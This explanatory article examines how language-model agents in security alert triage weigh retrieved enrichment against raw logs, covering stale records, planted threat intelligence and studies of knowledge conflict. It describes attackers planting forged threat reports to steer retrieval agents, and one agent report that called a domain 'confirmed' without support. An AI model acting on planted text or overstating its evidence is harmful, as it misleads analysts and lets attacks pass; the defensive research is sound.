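# Language models that trust retrieved context over log evidence in security alert triage

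## Alert triage, enrichment and the evidence in the logs

Security alert triage is the first decision on a warning from an organisation's monitoring systems, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst. This is the job of the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and handles alerts. Some SOCs now give part of the job to agents that run on large language models and can search logs, call other tools and write up a conclusion.

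Such an agent works from raw log evidence and enrichment. Raw log evidence consists of uninterpreted records that the systems involved write of events such as logons, processes and connections. Enrichment is information that the agent or its software fetches from elsewhere and attaches to the alert, such as the owner of a machine or the reputation of an internet address. Enrichment is usually right, and it often supplies the fact that settles a case. When it conflicts with the logs, though, a model may follow it and dismiss a real attack or escalate harmless activity, and the model can give a fluent explanation for either mistake.

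### Rules, alerts and closed alerts

A detection rule describes a pattern in the logs that deserves attention, such as a run of failed web requests from one address. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when they match a rule. The alert means only that the pattern occurred. Security teams write many rules broadly so as to miss little, which produces many alerts of the kind that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the rule has matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that environment, and an analyst can dismiss the alert only after checking the local context.

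Their test set replays four days of recorded network activity and contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack. One rule, which fires on successful mail-server logins, produced 433 alerts, all harmless. Another, which fires on a certain web-server error, produced 187, all from an attacker probing a website. An agent that closed all 1,247 alerts would be right 82% of the time but miss the entire attack.

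Escalating harmless activity wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst reviews the case and can correct the error. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack behind it can continue undetected.

Security teams don't go back to alerts they have closed because the volume of alerts leaves them little time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* that a team faces up to thousands of alerts a day, with one to five minutes for each. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated.

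### How many SOCs use agents

Estimates of AI adoption in security operations centres (SOCs) for 2026 range from a few percent to three quarters, largely because the surveys count different things. The most useful account is Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*, which covers a study by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings and on interviews with security chiefs and engineers who run the tools. They found that deployment was shallow, with the AI typically gathering enrichment, summarising investigations and drafting reports while human analysts still make the decisions. That fits Gartner's 2025 estimate that 1 to 5% of the market had adopted AI SOC agents. Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, quotes the same range from Gartner's 2026 edition.

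Surveys give higher numbers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used some kind of AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% had made these tools part of a defined workflow. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Flashpoint in which 25% of teams actively used agents for cyber defence and another 20% were running closed pilots. *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* (Infosecurity Magazine) covers a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by the start-up Strike48, in which 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, and 30% of teams gave them high or full autonomy.

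The 74% figure is hard to reconcile with Gartner's range unless many respondents counted pilots or assistants bundled with products they already owned. Agents that help with triage are spreading quickly, but agents that close alerts without human review are probably still uncommon.

### One alert from start to verdict

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent they built while working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. The agent runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on the SOC's own machines, so no sensitive data leaves the network. The model reasons about the alert, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it has enough for a report.

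The paper traces an alert about encrypted traffic between an address inside the university and an outside server. The rule linked the traffic to a command-and-control domain, which attackers use to control infected machines. The agent first searched the logs for connections between the two addresses. For enrichment, it then queried VirusTotal, which combines results from many scanning engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the server's IP address.

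The next step was to identify the machine. A search of a second log platform found the internal address behind the traffic. On most networks, a service called DHCP assigns addresses temporarily and records each assignment, called a lease. The agent looked up the lease to get the device's name and hardware identifier, and the university's directory listed the owner. The lease entry is timestamped within two minutes of the alert's first sighting, which matters because an address can pass from one device to another.

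The agent's last step was to give a verdict, which is the model's conclusion on an alert (malicious, benign or needs review), usually with a stated confidence and an explanation. Here it judged the alert "likely" malicious, citing repeated outbound connections and the VirusTotal result, and recommended containing the machine and blocking the domain. Banstola and colleagues count the case as a success, and nothing in it suggests otherwise. However, the agent's report called the domain a "confirmed" host for the attackers' software based on 17 detections out of 95, although no tool had returned the word "confirmed".

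Other designs give the model less freedom. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, 2026), software first runs a set of overview queries. The model then chooses among predefined queries, extracts the raw evidence from their results and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were significantly more accurate with this workflow than without it. Letting a model fetch evidence therefore helps, but difficulties arise when the items it fetches disagree.

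### Where enrichment fails and where logs fail

In a second ticket from the university SOC, enrichment misled the agent. The alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request, in traffic from an outside address to one of the organisation's web servers. The agent treated the rule match and the VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, classified the alert as malicious and recommended isolating the server. A human analyst then told it to check the traffic. The log showed a request for an ordinary image file whose name included the text "Reverse(1)", which resembles a database function. The request contained no database command, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

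The decisive record was available to the agent throughout. The system prompt in the paper's appendix includes the instruction to "avoid overreliance on VirusTotal", but the paper does not specify whether that line was there when the agent made the mistake.

An agent should not simply believe the logs, because they are incomplete. They exist only where someone has arranged to collect them. In Crowley's survey, 16% of respondents said their SOC covered all of their at-risk smart and industrial devices, and another 29% said it covered some. When Crowley asked senior security leaders for the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, the most common answer, at 24%, was a lack of visibility across the organisation. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can also delete or alter its records. A search can come back empty for reasons such as a wrong time window, and Tsegai and colleagues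 stress that an empty result shows only that one search found nothing.

Even complete and accurate logs don't record why someone acted. An administrator logon looks much the same whether the administrator or a thief typed the password. Enrichment can supply the missing context, such as a maintenance calendar, a list of approved testing tools, or a note that an account belongs to a backup system. Without it, an agent would have to escalate nearly every benign trigger, which would overwhelm the analysts. But an agent that closed every alert the enrichment appears to explain would miss any attacker whose activity fell under a benign label. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker's involvement, often because they are out of date.

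### The scanner example

The following case is constructed. It comes from no real incident, and it serves from here on as the standard illustration. An agent receives an alert about one address inside the organisation's network and collects these items:

| Item | Where it comes from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Connection records | Raw logs | The address tries to connect to hundreds of machines |
| Logon record | Raw logs | The address logs on to one of those machines as administrator |
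| Service record | Raw logs | The address installs a service, a program that runs in the background, on that machine |
| Asset inventory | Enrichment | The address belongs to an authorised vulnerability scanner; last confirmed 14 months ago |
| Lease record | Raw logs of the DHCP service | The address now belongs to a laptop |

Security teams use vulnerability scanners to find weaknesses in their own machines before an attacker does. A scanner can legitimately contact hundreds of machines, and many log on with administrator rights to inspect a machine from the inside. The new service is harder to explain, though some scanning tools do install one. An intruder trying to spread from a single compromised computer leaves much the same trail. The activity alone fits both explanations, and the inventory seems to show which is correct.

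A model that relies on the inventory closes the alert and plausibly explains that an approved scanner was running a normal scan. If an intruder controls the laptop, the closed alert is a missed attack, meaning an attack-related alert that triage closes.

The lease record removes the only reason for closing the alert, because the inventory entry describes a device that no longer holds the address. It does not prove an attack, since someone on the security team might have run a scan from a laptop. An analyst could probably settle the matter with one call to the laptop's owner, which is little effort compared with the harm a missed attack could do.

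### Conflict between sources, and what counts as a correct answer

Research on language models usually classifies such disagreements with a scheme that *Task Matters* (2025) credits to Xu and colleagues (2024). In a context-memory conflict, the text a model receives contradicts what it learned in training, as when a document names a head of government who took office after the training data ended. In a source conflict, which research papers call an inter-context conflict, two items in the model's input contradict each other. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated retrieved documents and deliberate misinformation as typical conflicting material. The scheme also includes intra-memory conflict, where a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes, but this has little bearing on triage.

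The scanner example is a source conflict, because the two records that contradict each other, the inventory entry and the lease record, are both in the model's input. The model could not have learned in training which laptop holds a particular internal address today, and the same is true of most of what a triage agent needs to know about its organisation. Training still plays a part, since general knowledge of how scanners behave makes the inventory entry look like a good explanation.

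Much of the wider literature, including *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), examines when a model prefers supplied text to its own memory, a problem known as context-memory conflict. This work has limited use for triage. A model with a strong preference for supplied text could still give either answer on the scanner alert, because both answers are in the supplied text.

An agent can also miss the conflict because its search is incomplete. If it reads the inventory entry and stops before looking up the lease, nothing in its input flatly contradicts the label. The fix in that case is another query, whereas an agent that has both records needs a better way of weighing them.

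Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents or records and placing them in a model's input before it answers. Enrichment in a triage agent is an instance of it. People who evaluate such systems distinguish faithfulness, which is whether the context supports the answer, from factuality, which is whether the answer is correct about the world. *Listen to the Context* (2025) applies this distinction to questions about climate. For both measures, the evaluator splits an answer into separate claims, finds evidence for each, and judges whether the evidence supports it. For faithfulness, the evidence is the passages the system retrieved for its answer. For factuality, the evaluator searches a whole knowledge base that stands in for the truth.

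In the scanner alert, the claim "this address belongs to an authorised scanner" is faithful to the inventory entry, but it is wrong about the network. Faithfulness also gives no clear answer when the context contradicts itself, as it does here, where the inventory entry supports the claim and the lease record a few lines later refutes it. A model that sticks closely to its context can give a SOC correct verdicts about its network only if it relies on the right part of that context.

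*When Context Misleads* (2026) takes a similar position. Its method weighs the user's prompt, the retrieved text and the model's memory according to what the user is asking for, rather than always trusting or always doubting the retrieved text. In triage, the weighing has to be between individual records, and it depends on source reliability, the probability that a given record is correct and current for the case at hand. The scanner's inventory entry, for example, may have been entirely reliable 14 months ago but be out of date now.

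## How enrichment becomes wrong, stale or misleading

A person or program writes a record about a device, account or website. Later, the agent's software looks it up by a key, such as an internet address or username, and puts a few of its fields into the model's input as text. Errors can enter at each step, and the final text seldom shows them. For example, "Authorised vulnerability scanner" reads the same whether the inventory entry is a day or 14 months old, unless the software also passes on the date.

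### Records that have aged

In the scanner example, a search for the address still returns the old inventory entry because the inventory and the DHCP service are separate systems. Nothing updated the inventory when the DHCP service leased the address to a laptop.

How quickly enrichment about an IP address goes stale depends on the network. Most published measurements cover the public addresses that internet providers assign to customers, and most are old. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) followed hosts for two months and found that over 60% kept one address, while some of the others changed about every 24 hours. RIPE Labs, the research site of Europe's address registry, reported work from about 2016 that found providers changing customers' addresses on a schedule, most commonly every 24 hours or a multiple of that. Customers of the provider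 Orange got a new address after even the shortest outage, so they could escape a blocklist by rebooting. *Beyond Counting* (2016) found some networks that limited address leases to 24 hours and others with very long leases. No single expiry period suits all addresses, because a reputation record for a home connection may be useless the next day, while one for a fixed server may hold for years.

The inventory entry for an internal address describes an earlier holder if the current lease began after someone last confirmed the entry. A SOC rarely has lease records for outside addresses, so it has to compare the date of the reputation record with the time of the event.

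Records about people also go out of date. Suppose a database administrator moves to the sales department. Until someone updates the identity table, an agent that sees her account exporting a database will find her old job title, which seems to explain the export. The directory log may show that an administrator removed her from the database group weeks earlier. If the export succeeded despite that removal, that is a reason to escalate.

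Threat-intelligence feeds tend to list indicators of compromise (addresses, domains or file fingerprints that analysts have linked to attacks) late and keep them too long. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), the median time from a phishing domain's registration to its blocklisting was 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered and 86 days for legitimate domains that they had compromised. The second figure may include time before the break-in. The averages, 206 and 332 days, are far higher because some domains went unlisted for very long periods. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), which covers 1.52 million domains flagged on VirusTotal, gives a median age of 60 days at first detection for attack domains of all kinds.

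Phishing sites often disappear soon after they are listed. *INFERMAL* (2025) checked malicious domains repeatedly for a month after listing, and concentrated its checks in the first two days because defenders typically deal with phishing within a day. A typical phishing domain may therefore look clean for its first two weeks and keep a malicious label after the site has gone. A compromised business website can also keep the label after it has been cleaned up.

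Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked indicators from 16 providers for six critical software flaws, most of them disclosed in 2023. For the flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, the first indicators appeared 30 days after disclosure. That first batch contained 44% of the 149 addresses the providers eventually published, and five days later they had published 98%. An agent that looked up one of the attackers' addresses in the first month would have found nothing, and a model can mistake that for a sign that the address is safe. The study did not measure how long indicators remain valid, but it cites a survey in which 46% of respondents were dissatisfied that feeds do not remove expired ones.

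Connection and name-lookup logs help reveal out-of-date enrichment. If the organisation's own name server answered that a domain did not exist, the domain's label refers to a site that is gone. When a feed has only just listed a domain, it is useful to search the logs for earlier connections to it, which the agent would have judged clean at the time.

### Lookups that return the wrong device, person or site

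A current record can still describe the wrong thing if the lookup key is not unique. Network address translation lets many devices share one public address. A feed may list that address because one customer's computer is infected, and an agent that looks up the address after seeing another customer's traffic gets the same record. The model then reads that a known malicious address has contacted the organisation.

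Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) examined 151 public blocklists in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*. Between 53% and 60% of the lists contained at least one reused address, meaning an address that several users share or that passes from one user to the next. Reused addresses accounted for between 30,600 and 45,100 listings, and one listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users for up to 44 days. APNIC's post about the same research, *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), reports that 56% of 65 network operators blamed address translation for blocklist errors and 76% blamed dynamic addresses. These figures reflect the operators' impressions. Of the same operators, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly.

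Websites share IP addresses too. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of blocklisted addresses hosted a single domain, so slightly more than half hosted more than one. The paper nevertheless concluded that good blocklists cause minimal collateral damage. Looking up the domain instead of the address removes much of this error, but not all. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* classed 10.7% of its flagged domains as legitimate sites that attackers had compromised. That figure is an estimate based on popularity and age, and it counts any domain that was at least three years old when first flagged. A visit to a legitimate page on such a site triggers the same label as a visit to a page the attackers planted.

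Enrichment can also make malicious activity look harmless, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Many organisations send web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of staff computers, so the firewall logs all of it under the proxy's address. When an agent looks up that address, the result correctly shows that it belongs to a proxy that normally contacts thousands of sites. If a computer behind the proxy is infected, the model's input doesn't identify it.

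Looking up a name can also return the wrong record. Two employees may share a name, and a directory search may return only the first match. Every Windows computer can have its own local account called "Administrator", and an agent that searches the central directory for that name may retrieve the record for a different, organisation-wide account.

The fields that distinguish these cases are usually in the logs, although an agent's software may drop them to save space. A translation record gives the internal address and port behind each outgoing connection, and the agent must match both port and time. The proxy's log identifies the computer that made the request and the full web address, which distinguishes a compromised page from the rest of the site. Windows logon records include a security identifier unique to the account, and a domain field that holds the computer's own name when the account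 is local.

### True statements that do not settle the case

Enrichment can be current, accurate and about the right thing, and still not settle whether activity is malicious. In March 2023, the phone-system company 3CX was distributing a version of its desktop program that contained malicious code. The program was an official release with 3CX's valid digital signature, which shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Mandiant, the incident-response firm that 3CX hired, found that attackers had reached the systems on which the company built its software through the computer of an employee who had installed a trading program called X_TRADER. Attackers had tampered with that installer too, and it also carried its vendor's signature.

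For an alert about the 3CX program, a signature check would have returned "valid" and the publisher's name, the software inventory would have listed the program as approved, and the deployment system would have shown an update from the official source. These results would all have been accurate, and an agent could have taken them as a complete explanation. But a signature only shows where a file came from, and a vendor will sign an attacker's code if the attacker controls its build system.

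The evidence lay in what the program did. According to Mandiant, it read encrypted icon files on the code-sharing site GitHub to find the addresses of the attackers' servers, then downloaded a tool that steals browser data. The log line to look for is a connection record that names both the program and the destination. A phone client that contacts GitHub and then a domain no other machine had used before the update deserves a closer look. GitHub's good reputation doesn't help, because it doesn't show what the program is for. New destinations after an update are also common and mostly harmless, so the log line justifies further checks but not a malicious verdict on its own. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) argues that the breach is a reason to require stronger evidence from AI agents before they close alerts.

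The same thing happens with email and takes the attacker much less effort. The Hacker News (2026) describes a campaign that sent fraudulent payment requests through PayPal's invoicing system. The sender passed every standard authentication check because the messages came from PayPal. A callback number in the payment note revealed the fraud, but a reputation lookup does not examine that field.

An up-to-date inventory would not fix this problem in the scanner example. If an intruder took over the scanner, the inventory entry for its address would stay the same. The scanner's job schedule and activity log could show whether anyone had started a scan at that hour.

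### Status fields and summaries from other tools

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual machines, removes or blocks malware it recognises, and records the outcome. Suppose it quarantines a malicious file and sets the alert's status to "mitigated". The SOC's platform copies the status, and the agent's software writes "threat mitigated" into the model's input. The status recorded only that the EDR software had quarantined one file, but the model may take the phrase to mean that the machine is clean.

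A widely repeated figure suggests that EDR software often reports infections as mitigated when they are still active. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) takes the figure from a report by Intezer, which sells an AI SOC platform. Intezer analysed 25 million alerts from its customers in 2025. It ran live memory scans, which search a running machine for malicious code, for 82,000 of them and found about 2,600 active infections. EDR software had already reported 51% of these, roughly 1,300 machines, as mitigated. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), Intezer's announcement of the report, gives the same result as 1.6% of scanned endpoints.

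Neither percentage measures how often a machine marked "mitigated" is still infected, which is the rate that matters for triage. Calculating it requires the number of scanned machines with that status, which neither article gives. If half of the scanned machines had it, about 3% of those labels were wrong. Intezer's announcements also do not explain how it selected machines for scanning. If it chose those that already looked suspicious, the error rate among ordinary mitigated alerts would be lower. The scans found well-known attack tools such as Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, so the figure is good evidence that the status can be wrong, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

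Severity labels have the same weakness, and Intezer's numbers for them are harder to use because two articles report them differently. The Hacker News reported in May that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents had begun as low-severity alerts, while Schonberg's article says that 1.9% of low-severity endpoint alerts were real incidents. Only the second figure would help an agent judge how far to trust the label.

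The October article rightly points out that a model should close an alert with high confidence if it sees only that the EDR software found and quarantined malware at low severity, because most such alerts are harmless. Better reasoning would not help without more evidence. The EDR software's detailed action log shows which file or process it acted on. Events on the machine after the status change matter more, especially if they show that the same process is still running or that the machine still connects regularly to an unfamiliar server.

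Summaries by earlier agents can mislead in the same way. If the university SOC saves its agent's report on the "confirmed" domain and another agent retrieves it next month, the second model treats "confirmed" as part of the domain's history. The original tool result, with its count and date, would show how much evidence supports that label.

### False, contradictory and planted threat intelligence

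Some feed entries are wrong from the start. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that writes threat reports from social media posts, and two experienced security engineers audited its output. Of 500 reports that overlapped with public feeds, 2.2% were false alarms and 3.6% contained an indicator that the source did not support. Across these reports and a second group absent from the feeds, the audit found 20 false alarms. In 12 of them, the system had listed the website of a news outlet, security vendor or reference source as an indicator because a post had discussed an article there. If a feed distributed such an entry, an employee who read the article could trigger an alert, and the enrichment would describe the news site as attack infrastructure even though the proxy log showed a browser opening an ordinary article.

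Older comparisons of established feeds point to more errors, although the rates are harder to determine. According to *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), the 2019 study *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, found little overlap between feeds and many false positives. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) found the same lack of overlap in paid feeds. The few indicators that two vendors shared appeared in the second vendor's feed a month later on average. An address's presence in one feed and absence from another is therefore very weak evidence of which feed is right.

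Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied what happens when models work with such material. They tested eight general-purpose models and seven specialised for cybersecurity on 28 tasks, such as linking an attack to a known group or deciding whether a domain belongs to attackers. Each task had between 900 and 4,100 cases, or about 54,000 in total, though some cases appear in more than one task. The paper sorts the failures into three categories:

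| Category | What goes wrong | General-purpose models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model links things that merely appear together | 20.42% | 11.64% |
| Contradictory knowledge | The answer follows an outdated or disputed account | 35.93% | 26.35% |
| Constrained generalisation | The model fits a new threat to a familiar pattern | 33.72% | 31.05% |

The percentages are shares of the whole dataset, and one case can fall into several categories. Within contradictory knowledge, the largest subtype for general-purpose models was conflicting reports about an attack, at 25.44%, followed by conflict between outdated and recent evidence, at 17.53%. The column for specialised models needs caution because it lists one subtype of spurious correlation at 17.67%, more than the 11.64% for the whole category.

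To assign the categories, the researchers compared each answer with a reference such as an official advisory, then had four language models label the failures. The labels disagreed in under 1.8% of cases, which people then checked. An answer counts as a "temporal contradiction" if it gives the wrong date for an event, whether or not the model had read sources with conflicting dates. The table therefore shows how often models fail in ways that contradictory intelligence could explain, but not how often the feeds themselves contain contradictions. The tasks also concern threat research more than closing alerts.

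One of the paper's cases, which is close to triage, concerns the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers. Some advisories claimed that the patches fully removed the threat, while others warned that web shells, small programs that attackers leave on a server to keep their access, survived the patching. A retrieval system built on the Qwen model wrongly concluded that the patches were enough. An agent investigating such a server could look for a script file created in a web folder before the patch date, and for requests to that file afterwards.

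Attackers can also plant false intelligence. Many feeds accept contributions from the public, and Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *AuthRank* that a forger can imitate the format and vocabulary of a genuine report. New threats are the easiest target, because there may be few honest documents to retrieve alongside the false one, and even a true report of a new attack contains claims that nobody has verified yet. They cite earlier research in which people, whatever their background, could not tell generated reports from real ones. If an agent searches in several steps, one planted document can also direct its later searches. Planted reports may lead an agent to waste effort on an invented threat or, worse, to accept a harmless explanation for a real one. The paper's evidence comes from experiments, so it doesn't show how common planted reports are in live feeds.

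Jia and colleagues respond by scoring each source's credibility, an approach discussed later with the other defences. A record's submission date and contributor may also offer clues, for instance if several matching reports came from new accounts in the same week. Logs can be used to check a report's claims, though not to prove that someone planted it. If a report links a domain to malware that installs a particular service, the machine's service records should show that installation. A missing entry counts against the report only if the organisation was collecting those records at the time.

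## How language models choose between conflicting sources

The outdated inventory entry in the scanner example does harm only if the model relies on it instead of the lease record. Researchers studied context-memory conflict, in which the text given to a model contradicts what it learned in training, before they studied conflicts between sources. The early studies show how readily a model repeats what it reads, and later experiments on source conflict reuse their methods.

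### From ignoring the text to repeating it

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly with the help of a passage. They then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, usually of the same kind. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. A model that still answered "Germany" was relying on memory, and one that answered "Taiwan" was relying on the passage. The researchers summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

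M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original name, and p_s is the share that give the substitute.

Their main model was T5, an open Google model that they trained further on question-answering data. After training on general questions, it rarely gave the substitute name more than half of the time, and it returned the original name in up to 20% of cases. After training on news questions, it returned the original in up to 75%. Larger versions relied more on memory. The concern in 2021 was therefore that models ignored the text they were given.

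Later work suggested the opposite. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Chen and others in which models with good retrieved passages relied on them almost exclusively. According to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), when Chen's team altered passages in the same study so that they no longer supported an answer, the models largely ignored the change and still gave a name from the passage. In triage, a model might likewise ignore the word "formerly" in an inventory note that reads "formerly an authorised scanner", although the study did not test such notes.

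*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explained much of the difference between the early and later results. The researchers first asked eight models a set of questions without any supporting text and recorded each model's answer and explanation. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. Another model checked that each passage supported the answer it was written for, and the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation.

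When the researchers only swapped a name in a text, as the 2021 study had done, the models mostly kept their answers. Such edits leave clues that the text was altered. For example, one edited text called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. The fluent passages had no such flaws, and the models mostly changed their answers to match them. When two passages contradicted the model's answer and none supported it, ChatGPT kept its answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%, excluding "uncertain" replies. These figures measure how often the models complied with the passages, not how often they were misled, because about half of GPT-4's original answers were wrong and the rival answer was sometimes true.

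Most enrichment resembles the fluent passages more than the clumsy edits, because even an outdated inventory entry is internally consistent.

### Confidence and plausibility

The override rate measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after reading something false. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured it for six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document that contained the answer. The researchers changed that answer by varying amounts, for example by multiplying a dose by factors from 0.1 to 10.

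| Model | Followed a false document after a correct unaided answer (override rate) | Followed a correct document after a wrong unaided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often. A model can therefore use correct retrieved text without trusting everything it retrieves. The paper's summary says that models override correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", but this is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

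Models were less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the answer it gave without the document. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models were also less likely to follow the document when its error was larger. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document, while the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted a document's false figure of 45 mg but rejected 300 mg. There were exceptions to this pattern, such as GPT-4o accepting a sports record ten times the reference value.

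Wu and colleagues included far more false documents than a normal search would return, so their rates do not predict how often a deployed system goes wrong. Their questions also each have a single factual answer and need no reasoning across several records.

On the scanner alert, the model has no remembered answer that could conflict with the inventory entry. The entry is also plausible, because a vulnerability scanner would explain the hundreds of connections. If it had called the address a printer, the connections would have looked odd, and the model might have questioned the entry. If the findings carry over to triage, the most dangerous enrichment errors are those that fit the activity in the logs.

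Researchers disagree about how firmly models hold on to wrong answers. Jin and colleagues gave ChatGPT three pieces of correct evidence against its wrong answers to general questions, and its memorisation ratio, which measures how often it kept its own answer over the one in the evidence, was still 50.7%. With three pieces of false evidence against its correct answers, the ratio was only 18.1%, so the model held on to wrong answers more than correct ones, the reverse of what is desirable. In Wu and colleagues' test, however, GPT-3.5, a version of the same model, kept its wrong answer in only 5.7% of cases. The two teams used different questions and scoring, and neither result settles the question.

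### What newer models do

Newer open models still follow text that contradicts what they learned. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,000 questions from each of three collections. With ordinary retrieval, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer in 58 to 67% of cases, Llama 3 8B in 70 to 73% and Qwen3 8B in 75 to 78%. Yu and colleagues wanted the model to follow the passage, so they counted the remaining cases as failures, whereas Wu and colleagues counted following the passage as an error whenever it was false. The right measure for a SOC depends on how reliable its sources are.

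These rates also depend on the set-up. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on the same kind of name-swapping questions, and only 36.7% of its replies gave the passage's answer alone. Yu and colleagues had put two worked examples and specific instructions in the prompt, and they scored answers differently. So a percentage from one of these studies is a poor guide to how a triage agent with its own prompt will behave.

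Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, on questions it had answered correctly unaided. They supplied false facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked records. Although the model was free to use its own knowledge, it gave the right answer in only 8.2% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 12.0% of cases, but it gave a wrong answer in only about 20% and declined to answer in most of the rest. Declining is the safer failure in triage, where it corresponds to sending the alert to an analyst. None of these experiments included the leading commercial models of 2026.

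### Recall and copying inside the model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a score. Pham Van and Tran cite research by Ortu and colleagues (2024) that explains context-memory conflict as a competition between two processes. Recall uses an association that the model stored in training, such as the one between France and Paris. Copying repeats a word from the input, such as "Lyon" from a sentence that calls Lyon the capital of France. In this example, recall raises the score of "Paris" and copying raises the score of "Lyon", and the model tends to answer with the higher-scoring word.

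Yu Zhao and colleagues (2025) found traces of both conflicting answers inside the model even when its output gave only one. A reply that gives only one answer is therefore not evidence that the model failed to represent the other.

This account would explain the effect of confidence in ClashEval, since a strong stored association is harder for copying to override. Yu and colleagues found that the conflict is concentrated in a few tokens, mostly the names and numbers that carry the answer, and barely affects words such as "the".

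The scanner example probably works differently, because the model could copy either "scanner" or "laptop" from its context. Recall can affect the choice only through the model's general knowledge of how scanners behave. That would favour "scanner", but the studies of recall and copying did not test two competing records.

### One internal direction that shifts trust

Lou and colleagues looked for a way to control the choice from inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers that represents its current state. The researchers collected questions that a model answered correctly on its own and in four rewordings, but answered wrongly when a passage supplied a false answer. They recorded the model's state at the end of the prompt, with and without the passage, and found the layer where the average states pointed in the most different directions.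 The difference between those averages gave them a direction, v. They then changed the state h at that layer while the model processed a new prompt:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative α pushes it towards the passage.

The method worked on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the name-swapping questions, a push towards memory raised the share of replies that gave the remembered answer from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 46.5% to 54.6% for Qwen3 8B. A push towards the passage raised the share of Qwen3's replies that used the passage from 36.7% to 56.0%. When α was changed gradually, a reply could shift from one answer to mixed or hesitant wording, and then to the other answer. This fits the finding that both answers leave traces inside the model.

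A direction learned from one kind of question often worked on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one new test, though only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. It also improved scores on tasks with retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules, mostly by a few points. The largest gain, from 62% to 82% for Llama, came on a benchmark that supplies deliberately false documents and counts following them as correct, so it reflects closer adherence to the input rather than better judgement.

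Part of the effect may come simply from having text in the prompt. Lou and colleagues computed comparison directions from prompts with irrelevant or agreeing passages, and these were weaker but pointed almost the same way as the original. Steering also reduced accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions the models had answered perfectly, it fell to between 81% and 98% when they were steered towards memory, and to between 86% and 92% when they were steered towards the input.

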